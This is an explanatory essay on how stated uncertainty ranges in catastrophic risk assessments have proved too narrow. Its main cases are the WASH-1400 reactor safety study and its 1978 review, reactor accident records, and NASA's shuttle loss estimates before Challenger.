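# The record of overconfident uncertainty ranges in catastrophic risk assessments

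## What an uncertainty range claims and how it can be checked

A catastrophic risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a rare and very harmful event is, or of how much harm it would do. Engineers make these assessments for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, seismologists for earthquakes, and epidemiologists for epidemics. Because evidence on rare events is thin, assessors often add a range to their best guess and state the probability that the true value falls within it. For example, they might estimate that an epidemic will kill 20,000 people next month, with a 90% chance that the number is between 12,000 and 35,000. In a number of well-known cases, expert review or the event itself later showed that the range was too narrow. Forecasters now also give ranges for the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), but there is no record of such catastrophes to test them against.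 Whether the older record can be used to correct these newer ranges depends first on what an assessor claims by giving a range and what would count as evidence against that claim.

### Coverage and calibration

An uncertainty range consists of a lower and an upper value, and the assessor claims that the true value lies between them with a given probability. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a common method in which an interviewer asks an expert for three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The first and last numbers bound a 90% range. An expert who gives such ranges is proposing a statistical hypothesis that analysts can test once they know enough of the true values.

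Testing uncertainty ranges requires a set of them, because a single range either contains the true value or misses it. Coverage is the share of ranges in the set that contain the true value. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 90% ranges are calibrated if their coverage is 90%. Coverage can be far below the stated probability. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by having them put 99% ranges around their own answers to estimation questions. Average coverage was 65%, which means 35 in every hundred ranges missed the true value, compared with one in a hundred for calibrated ranges.

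Analysts usually consult experts because they cannot look up the answer, which also makes the experts' ranges hard to score. Colson and Cooke address this with calibration questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers the analyst knows or soon will. In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, researchers asked nine experts about fish catches and spending on sport fishing in 2006, before government agencies had published the figures. The same experts also estimated what those quantities would have been if the invaders had never arrived, which nobody can observe. Comparing the experts' ranges with the published figures gave some indication of how far to trust their other ranges.

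### One miss and many

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten independent quantities. If the ranges are calibrated, the probability that exactly *k* of them miss the true value is C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* ranges out of ten. A calibrated expert should expect one miss on average. Colson and Cooke give the probabilities that such an expert has three or more, four or more, and five or more misses. The other entries in the table below follow from the same formula, including those for two experts whose stated 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% or 50% of the time.

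| Misses among ten ranges | True coverage 90% | True coverage 70% | True coverage 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 3 or more | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 4 or more | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 5 or more | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

One miss is little evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated expert will probably have at least one too. Five or more misses are about 380 times as likely from the expert with 50% coverage as from the calibrated one (0.623 against 0.00163, before the rounding in the table). Ten ranges are still a weak test for milder overconfidence, since an expert with 70% coverage has a 38% chance of two misses or fewer, which would raise no suspicion.

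The arithmetic also requires the errors to be independent, and in risk assessments they often aren't. If an epidemic model underestimates how fast a disease spreads, its ranges for ten successive weeks may all miss, and those ten misses provide little more evidence than one. The size of a miss is also evidence, but its strength depends on whether the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under the normal curve.

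Scoring assessors on coverage alone would reward them for giving very wide ranges. In an example from Colson and Cooke, experts estimate the share of a population that a hazard has reached, and a range from 0.03 to 0.90 is much less informative to a decision maker than one from 0.05 to 0.10. The narrow range is better only if the expert who gave it is accurate. Their scoring method therefore multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for informativeness. Accuracy scores differ between experts by several orders of magnitude and informativeness scores by a factor of about three, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

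### Overprecision and bias

A set of ranges can fall short of its stated coverage because the ranges are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. Bias is a tendency for best guesses to err in one direction. Overprecision is the habit of stating ranges that are too narrow, whether or not the best guesses are biased. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) illustrates the difference with a ten-question quiz. A student who believes she got five answers right, but got three, has overestimated her score by two, and if she does so on quiz after quiz, her guesses are biased. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, at most ten should be wrong, so the group is overprecise if 20 of them scored more than five.

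Overprecision and bias can both cause low coverage, but they produce different patterns of misses. If errors follow a normal curve, a calibrated 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) to either side of the best guess. An assessor who centres the ranges correctly but makes them half as wide gets a coverage of 59%, with misses equally common on both sides. If the width is right but the best guesses are one standard deviation too high, coverage is 74%, and nearly all the true values outside the range fall below it. Widening these biased ranges by about 40% would bring coverage back to 90% without making the best guesses any more accurate.

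Psychologists have found that overprecision is common. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

### Ranges for quantities and ranges for probabilities

A forecast range for deaths in an epidemic or the area of Arctic sea ice can be checked once the month or season is over, by seeing whether the count or measurement falls inside it. Many catastrophic risk assessments instead give a range for the probability of an accident, and no single event can contradict such a range.

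Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain the reasoning behind this second sort of range. They use "frequency" for how often something happens over repeated trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they define by comparison with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. A person can then have probabilities about a frequency. Someone about to toss a coin 10,000 times does not know what share of the tosses will come up heads, but can assign probabilities to the possible shares. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reactor risk is most often expressed as an accident frequency with a probability distribution around it.

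An assessment might put the frequency of core damage (serious damage to a reactor's fuel) between one in a million and one in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Under every value in that range, an accident next year is unlikely but possible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates this with a pair of dice. Seven is the most likely total, with a probability of only 17%, and rolling a twelve does not refute a model that ranked twelve among the least likely totals. Similarly, an accident of a supposedly improbable type does not prove an assessment wrong. Comparing the accident's causes with those in the model is more informative.

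Counting accidents over many reactor-years gives a firmer check, but a slow one. Light-water reactors in the United States had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Treating all the plants as identical, the NRC derives a 90% range of roughly one in 100,000 to eight in 10,000 per reactor-year, an 80-fold spread. Plant operators' own calculations for 61 reactor units, most of them from 2008 or later, gave single estimates from four in a million to one in 10,000. Most of that span lies within the NRC's range, so the accident count neither confirms the operators' figures nor rules them out.

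A larger sample narrows the range but introduces other problems. Six core damage accidents worldwide in 15,400 reactor-years yield a range of two to seven per 10,000 reactor-years, all of it above the highest of the American operators' estimates. The calculation pools Chernobyl with American plants of quite different design, and it counts three meltdowns at Fukushima, in one disaster at one site, as separate events. The NRC rejects such pooled figures as a basis for decisions about particular plants, since plants differ and have changed over time. It accepts, however, that a large gap between the pooled and calculated figures is a reason to re-examine how analysts build their models. That seems fair, since the worldwide count is better evidence that the calculations may leave something out than it is about the risk at any one reactor.

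If an accident has not happened in *n* trials, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this simple rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. An event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of not occurring in *n* trials, and that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A surgeon with 300 uneventful operations can therefore exclude only a risk above 1%. Showing in this way that an accident has a frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year would take 30,000 reactor-years without one.

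Analysts can check the parts of a calculation much sooner than the whole. The NRC compared the component failure rates in earlier reactor assessments with operating experience and found them broadly consistent. Such agreement supports a calculation's inputs but does not show whether the analysts combined them correctly.

### What published ranges usually leave out

Reactor estimates come from probabilistic risk assessments, which combine the failure probabilities of parts into the probability of an accident. The NRC manual *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty about input values from uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about completeness.

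Analysts assign a probability distribution to each input, such as the failure rate of a pump or the chance that an operator makes a mistake. Software then carries these distributions through the calculation to produce a range for the accident frequency.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the calculation has the right structure. For instance, engineers may disagree on whether a cooling system needs one working pump or two in a given emergency, and the answer changes the logic of the calculation. According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts usually choose one version and then check how much the result changes under another. Few analysts instead give each version a weight, which would make the final range reflect the disagreement.

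Suppose, for example, that two backup pumps have the same chance of failing when needed, somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is between one in 40,000 and one in 2,500. But suppose the true rate is 1%, and one pump failure in ten is a "common cause failure", meaning that its cause, such as a flooded room, disables both pumps. The chance of losing both is then about one in 900. This is well above the top of the range, even though the failure rate was within its stated limits, because the calculation wrongly assumed independence.

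Completeness uncertainty comes from causes that an assessment omits. Analysts may knowingly leave out fires that an earthquake would start, or the effects of ageing and poor management, because they lack money or an agreed method. Other causes are missing because nobody has thought of them. A French study published in 1990 found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent with a reactor at low power or shut down as at full power, which prompted the NRC to commission analyses of those states at two American plants. The total accident frequency is the sum over all the scenarios on the list, so omitting a cause can only lower the estimate. It also leaves the uncertainty range too narrow.

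Kaplan and Garrick handle omissions by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has yet occurred. This at least makes the analyst estimate how often omitted scenarios occur, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. When an unlisted scenario does occur, the analyst moves it onto the list, so the "other" category never contains a recorded event. And by the rule that Eypasch and colleagues recommend, even 3,840 reactor-years without an event exclude only frequencies above about eight in 10,000 per reactor-year, several times the operators' highest estimate for all causes together.

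Published uncertainty ranges for reactor accidents typically account only for uncertainty in the input values, according to the NRC. In most of the 1980s studies for which it gives figures, the upper end of the 90% range was nearly ten times the lower end or more, without any allowance for a wrong model or a missing cause. The stated 90% therefore holds only if the model is right and includes every cause.

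The width of a range can affect whether an estimate falls below a risk limit, the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or developer says it will accept. The NRC compares the mean of the distribution with the limit, and the mean is sensitive to the upper end of the range. In the NRC's example, a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale has a median of 1 in 100,000 but a mean of 2.7 in 100,000. A wider range around the same median would have a higher mean. An assessor who states too narrow a range can therefore report a risk below the limit when the proper width would have put it above.

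## The 1978 Lewis review of the WASH-1400 reactor study

Probabilistic risk assessment of reactors began in earnest with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed some 60 people over three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They estimated the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that this range was too narrow. No commercial reactor of the type studied had yet melted its core, so the reviewers had to judge the range by how the analysts had derived it.

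Rasmussen's team had little earlier work to rely on. As Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a contractor in the 1960s had used the little operating data available to estimate that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. Rasmussen warned at the outset of "a significant lack of precision in our final result".

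### From failed parts to a melted core

The team began with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. In a simplified example in WASH-1400, four things matter after the pipe bursts: electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the soundness of the containment building. Two outcomes for each make 16 sequences. None of the other systems works without electricity, so the analysts deleted the sequences in which the power fails but another system works. They calculated the frequency of each remaining sequence by multiplying the frequency of the burst pipe by the probability of each later failure, given the earlier failures.

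The team found those probabilities by drawing fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to its possible causes. Safety equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls, so losing either one disables it. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing the equipment is about two in 1,000. The alternating current is lost only if both the outside grid and the plant's own generators fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of those two failures. The tree continues downwards until it reaches parts, such as pumps and valves, for which failure records exist.

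One sequence in the study's calculation starts with a loss of outside power, which happens about 0.2 times per reactor-year. The backup cooling-water system then has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of failing, nearly four times the usual figure, because some of its pumps now depend on the diesel generators. The chance that nobody restores outside power within about an hour is also 0.2. Multiplying the three gives six core melts per million reactor-years. Small breaks in the cooling system, between half an inch and two inches across, contributed the most at the study's pressurised-water reactor, about 20 core melts per million reactor-years. Adding up the sequences gave the total of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

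### How the team built the error band

The analysts usually gave the failure rate of each part a range whose top was 10 or 100 times its bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. They assumed each rate followed a log-normal distribution, which is a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. A computer then drew a random value for every rate, calculated the probability that the system would fail, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of results. For the overall core-melt probability, the factor of five in either direction gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

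The total can be less uncertain than many of its parts because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose ten accident sequences contribute equally to the total, and the frequency of each is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. If the ten errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of roughly three. But the estimates may share an error, for instance because valves fail more often in reactors than in the chemical plants that supplied the data. In that case the total is as uncertain as each of its parts.

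Several failures can share one cause. The WASH-1400 team looked for these common cause failures, which the study calls "common mode" failures, at every stage. Analysts traced equipment that several systems shared and checked whether one worker could disable several components during maintenance. Where they could not model a connection, they used what became known as the square-root bounding model. They calculated the probability once as if the failures were independent and once as if they were closely linked, then took the square root of the product.

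In the pressurised-water reactor that WASH-1400 studied, two check valves in a row kept water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of an emergency cooling system that could withstand only 600. If both valves failed, the cooling system's pipes would burst outside the containment building, disabling the system and giving radioactivity a direct way out. Operators could not tell if one valve had failed open, so the plant might run for years with a single barrier. WASH-1400 put the frequency of this accident at four in a million per year and calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut it by a factor of about 20.

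For a simpler version with round numbers, let each valve have a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed.

| Assumption about the two valves | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 failure in 100 has a cause that disables both | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 failure in 10 has a cause that disables both | 1 in 9,900 |
| Every failure has a cause that disables both | 1 in 1,000 |
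| Square-root rule applied to the two extremes | 1 in 32,000 |

Assuming independence shrinks the range as well as the estimate. Suppose the estimate of one in 1,000 for a valve's chance of failing is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Two valves of the same make have the same unknown failure rate, so an estimate that is ten times too low for one is ten times too low for the other. The chance that both fail is then uncertain by a factor of 100. An analyst who draws the two rates separately in the simulation will get a factor of only 26, because a high draw for one valve is often paired with a low draw for the other. The top of that narrower range is about one in 39,000. As with a pair of backup pumps, the true chance is higher than that if one valve failure in ten has a common cause that disables both.

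Lewis and colleagues objected most strongly to the use of the square-root rule on control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 involved all the rods, it would be one in a million. The square-root rule put the answer midway between these bounds on a logarithmic scale, at one in a billion. The reviewers considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to choose that midpoint. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind", they wrote. An ordinary average of the two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the rule's result. The rule also replaced a millionfold gap between the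 bounds with a single number, so the final error band did not include the uncertainty represented by that gap.

Operating experience provided a partial check on WASH-1400's estimate of the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, plant staff found the whole shutdown system inoperable. From this one event in 659 reactor-years, NRC staff calculated that the system would fail about six times in every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. WASH-1400 was still far closer to the NRC figure than the reactor manufacturer General Electric had been. According to Wellock, the company had put the chance of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

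### What the reviewers concluded

The NRC set up the review group in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings about the study and especially its executive summary. The seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the dispute. After a year's work they could not say whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated". They could not say by how much. They thought a factor of five was too small, but they did not have time to produce a better number.

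Thin data were one reason the study's uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The team had derived some distributions from only a handful of observations, and much of the evidence came from equipment outside the nuclear industry. Lewis and colleagues accepted that this was the best anyone could do, but thought the team had often failed to carry the resulting uncertainty through to the end of the calculation. Besides the control rods, they identified errors in the study's treatment of how a containment building might fail and of the biological effects of radiation. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the range. At the boiling-water reactor in the study, an automatic pump trip cut the calculated chance of a melt after one kind of shutdown failure by a factor of ten, but many reactors in 1975 lacked this feature.

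Some of the statistical faults mattered less than critics supposed. Rasmussen's team had fitted log-normal curves to nearly everything, including data that did not look log-normal, but the reviewers thought this would rarely put a figure out by more than a factor of two or three. Other methods were wrong. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. The last four of eleven pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because the tank that supplied all four with compressed air had run out. The team treated this as a random failure time and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers noted that the same formula gives a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

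The WASH-1400 team had judged that fires added about a fifth to the core-melt probability, which lay within the uncertainty of the total. They thought earthquakes hardly mattered. They estimated that a single safety system had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a moderate earthquake, and used the square-root rule to get three in 100,000 for two systems together. Lewis and colleagues objected that an earthquake shakes the entire plant, and that the team had forgotten to count how many different pairs of systems could fail. Other researchers, starting from different assumptions, had concluded that earthquakes might contribute significantly. The reviewers did not claim to know who was right, but they were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error were negligible.

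The reviewers suspected that the study gave operators too little credit for stopping accidents, and that it missed some sequences in which people make matters worse. The first error would make the risk estimate too high and the second would make it too low. Browns Ferry showed both kinds of behaviour, since a worker's mistake started the fire and the staff then improvised and saved the reactor. Many inputs also used the cautious values that regulators prefer, which raised the estimate, while the weak treatment of common causes probably lowered it. The group could therefore be certain that the uncertainty range was too narrow without knowing whether the estimate was too high or too low. Errors in opposite directions may cancel in the best guess, but each one makes the result more uncertain as long as nobody knows its size.

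The reviewers found that the advisers who estimated the health effects of radiation did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion, so the team stated a narrower uncertainty range than a more varied group would have. For cancers from low dose rates, the reviewers thought an upper limit about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists.

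Despite these criticisms, the review group called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, particularly for identifying which accidents matter most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show that the core-melt probability was far below the limit set by experience. Where data were poor, the group preferred upper and lower bounds to a single figure. It also found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. One outside critic counted 45 deficiencies in the draft, 34 of which remained in the final version.

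### The NRC and the industry respond

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which had stated that 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American population centre. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. It told its staff that they could use the study to compare designs or rank accidents, with due attention to the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone comparing nuclear with other risks had to state the wide uncertainty and point out how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can confirm.

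The electricity industry disputed the direction of the error more than the width of the range. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by Science Applications, Inc. for the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by as much as a factor of four. Although this analysis was friendly to the study's safety case, it found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. That figure comes from a single reanalysis of a single study, which is a weak basis for a general widening factor.

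A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, also titled *WASH-1400*, compared the study with the operating record of American, foreign and naval reactors. It disputed the reviewers' phrase "greatly understated" and argued that the median could be too low by no more than a factor of four, which would cap the core-melt frequency at one in 5,000 per reactor-year. Operating experience alone could hardly have supported so tight a limit, since that would take 15,000 reactor-years without an accident, and an accident had already occurred by 1981. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 2,000 reactor-years in the US Navy, which were of doubtful relevance, and several hundred at commercial plants.

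### The estimate against later evidence

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, who misunderstood what was happening, cut back the emergency cooling. The accident fitted WASH-1400's finding that small losses of coolant, disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error were important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was neglecting all three. Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident and says that its reputation later recovered.

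The accident is weaker evidence about the number itself. At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years that NRC staff had counted by the time of the review is about 3%. At the top of the stated range, one in 4,000, it is 15%. An early accident is therefore about five times as likely at the higher rate, which is some evidence for that rate, but the accident could still plausibly have been bad luck.

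Accident precursor studies add near misses to the record of actual accidents. Analysts collect events in which some safeguards failed, estimate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too, and add up these chances. Oak Ridge National Laboratory produced the first such study for the NRC in 1982. It covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated roughly two to five severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the central estimate in WASH-1400. Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire accounted for much of the total, and industry reviewers argued for a far lower figure. The method is only partly independent of the study it tests, because it also relies on a model to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail.

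In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a new assessment of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For accidents that begin with failures inside the plant, the new mean estimates were about one in 25,000 per year at Surry and one in 220,000 at Peach Bottom. These figures do not suggest that the old estimate was too low. But the analysts also found that fires and earthquakes at the two plants could add as much risk as internal failures or more, so the reviewers' doubts on that point were justified. The new ranges for internal failures were not consistently wider than the old one. At Surry the top of the 90% range was about 19 times the bottom, compared with 25 times in WASH-1400. Since the plants had changed in the meantime, and one calculation cannot verify another, NUREG-1150 is better evidence of how analysts'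 views developed than of whether the first estimate was right.

Actual core damage accidents are the firmest evidence, though the result depends on which ones are counted. The table uses the NRC's figures for total accidents in America and worldwide. For each total, it gives the probability of at least that many accidents if the frequency were at the centre or top of the study's range.

| Accidents counted | Observed rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Probability if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Probability if it is 1 in 4,000 |
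|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 1 in 3,840 reactor-years | 2.6 | 17% | 62% |
| World: 6 in 15,400 | 3.9 | 0.02% | 19% |
| World, with Fukushima as one accident: 4 | 2.6 | 0.8% | 54% |
| World, with Fukushima as one and without Chernobyl: 3 | 1.9 | 4% | 74% |

There is a good case for the lower counts, since the study never covered Chernobyl's Soviet design, and a single tsunami, higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. But leaving Fukushima out altogether would be a mistake. Its reactors were boiling-water reactors of American design, and the reviewers had feared events that, like the tsunami, disable several safety systems together. They listed floods and tsunamis among the common causes to guard against, whereas Rasmussen's team had expected tidal waves and other external causes to add little to the risk.

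The American record alone is compatible with the central estimate of one in 20,000. The worldwide counts all suggest a frequency four to eight times that estimate, which is close to the top of the stated range or somewhat above it. These counts cannot show whether the study was wrong about American plants in 1975 or whether reactors elsewhere were more dangerous. They also cannot show whether the range was too narrow or the central estimate was too low.

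In 1978, accident counts were even less informative. No core had melted in 659 reactor-years, which ruled out only frequencies above about one in 220 per reactor-year, some 90 times the study's central estimate. The reviewers could still use the study's calculation to show that its range was too narrow and to identify the assumptions responsible. They could not use it to determine the net effect of errors in opposite directions. The industry's analysts tried to do so and concluded that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high. If the true frequency had been that low, about one in 240,000, there would have been less than a 2% chance of even one core damage accident in the American record to date.

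## Space shuttle loss estimates compared with the flight record

NASA's space shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and on two of those flights all seven astronauts aboard died. On 28 January 1986, on the 25th flight, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's two solid-fuel boosters and burned a hole in the shuttle's large fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because insulating foam from the tank had punctured its wing during launch. Two losses are a small sample, but NASA staff had given such different estimates of the risk that even this record can help to choose between them.

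The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), his appendix to the commission's report, gives the range of estimates for the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew as roughly one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures, and management gave the low ones. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

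### How Feynman obtained the figures

Feynman's best-known comparison comes from a meeting with three engineers and a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which he described in a lecture about the investigation (Feynman, 1987). He asked each to write on a slip of paper the probability that a flight would fail because of its main engines. All three engineers wrote about one in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was one in 100,000.

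In the appendix's longer list of engine failure estimates, the Marshall engineers' figure is one in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated one in 10,000, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA thought one or two in 100 reasonable. The engineers' estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Feynman also made a rough calculation. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is one surprise per 500 engine flights. A shuttle has three engines but can survive some failures, so he concluded that nobody could justify a risk estimate below one in 500 per mission. Faults that engineers knew about but had not fixed would add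 to that risk.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, made the estimate of one in 100 for the boosters. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges that ground controllers could use to destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. A fairer figure, which left out the first flights of new designs, was perhaps one in 50. Special care with parts and inspection might bring it below one in 100, but one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. These rates are for a single rocket, and the shuttle had two. Ullian argued for the charges, citing a risk of about one in 100, and senior NASA officials answered that it was one in 100,000.

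### Where one in 100,000 came from

NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told two House subcommittees in March 1986 that one failure in 100,000 uses was a "design objective", which the agency had set by engineering judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* (1986), he said NASA had once tried calculating such risks for the Apollo moon missions, but the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

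Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the pessimism to analysts' use of cautious failure rates for the parts, which made the combined risk estimate far too high. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* offers a less flattering explanation, that NASA gave up risk analysis to avoid alarming the public. Either way, the agency entered the shuttle era without a method for checking its experts' opinions, and it required analysts on early shuttle studies to use those opinions as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 without formal analysis, and the analysts then estimated the risk for the whole shuttle at about one in several thousand.

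Reviewers who started from the record of earlier rockets got much higher figures than NASA. A federal panel that assessed launches carrying plutonium estimated the chance of a booster failure at one in 1,000, based on 1,903 launches. Its members had raised the difference with NASA several times before the accident, and one testified that they "couldn't stretch the historical data" to fit the agency's number. The contractor Teledyne Energy Systems also used historical failure rates in a study for the Air Force, and found "no quantitative justification at all" for the more optimistic estimates, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass Rep Demands Explanation on Booster* (1986). After the accident, a National Academies review took one in 50 as the failure rate of a mature solid rocket, and therefore one in 25 for a pair.

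Silveira objected that such calculations ignored advances in design and the extra safety margins of rockets that carry people. The objection is reasonable, and it helps explain why similar records led to estimates as different as one in 25 and one in 1,000. But those improvements would have had to make the boosters 2,000 times safer to lower the risk from one in 50 to one in 100,000. Ullian, who allowed for special care, expected them to cut the risk by little more than half.

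Management gave its estimate of one in 100,000 without a range, so it is poor evidence that experts make their ranges too narrow. It is better evidence that an organisation can suppress disagreement among its own people. A range covering the estimates Feynman found inside NASA would have spanned a factor of 1,000. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, recounts that the Rogers Commission criticised managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally without telling the levels above them.

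### What one loss in 25 flights implies

If the risk is the same on every flight, the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 0.00025 under management's estimate of one in 100,000 (1 − 0.99999^25) and 0.22 under the engineers' estimate of one in 100 (1 − 0.99^25). The accident was therefore nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Someone who was initially 99% sure of management's estimate and 1% sure of the engineers' should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' estimate after the accident.

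The calculation is stronger evidence against management's estimate than for a risk of exactly one in 100. If the engineers' estimate was right, there was still a 78% chance of no loss in 25 flights, and a higher risk would have made the accident less surprising.

### How damaged seals became evidence of safety

Two rubber O-rings sealed each booster joint. On several flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded a ring or blown past it. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, but because the shuttle came back each time, NASA officials concluded that similar damage would be acceptable on the next flight. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot does not make the next one safer.

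On one flight the erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Engineers normally use that term for the extra load a structure can bear without damage. Feynman wrote that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the design has already failed.

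Officials also relied on a formula that predicted the depth of erosion from the heat of the gas. Some of the measurements used to fit the formula were twice the fitted value, and others were half. If the formula predicted erosion to a third of the radius, and its errors followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, erosion would reach the full radius about 6% of the time if a factor of two were one standard deviation, or about 0.1% of the time if 95% of the errors were smaller than a factor of two. Even 0.1% is nearly 100 times management's figure for losing the entire shuttle. The second ring offered some protection, but a NASA briefing listed the lack of a good secondary seal as "most critical" and also concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

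Past flights also did not cover the conditions of Challenger's last launch, which took place at 29 °F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that cold rubber returns to its shape too slowly to close a gap. They advised against launching below 53 °F, but their managers overruled them.

NASA counted the flights with damaged seals as successes, which gave it 24 successes and no failures. Even on that count, 24 safe flights exclude only a risk above about 12% per flight, so the record could not rule out a risk of one in ten, let alone support an estimate of one in 100,000. Treating the flights with damaged seals as near misses would have raised the estimate. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Stanley Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

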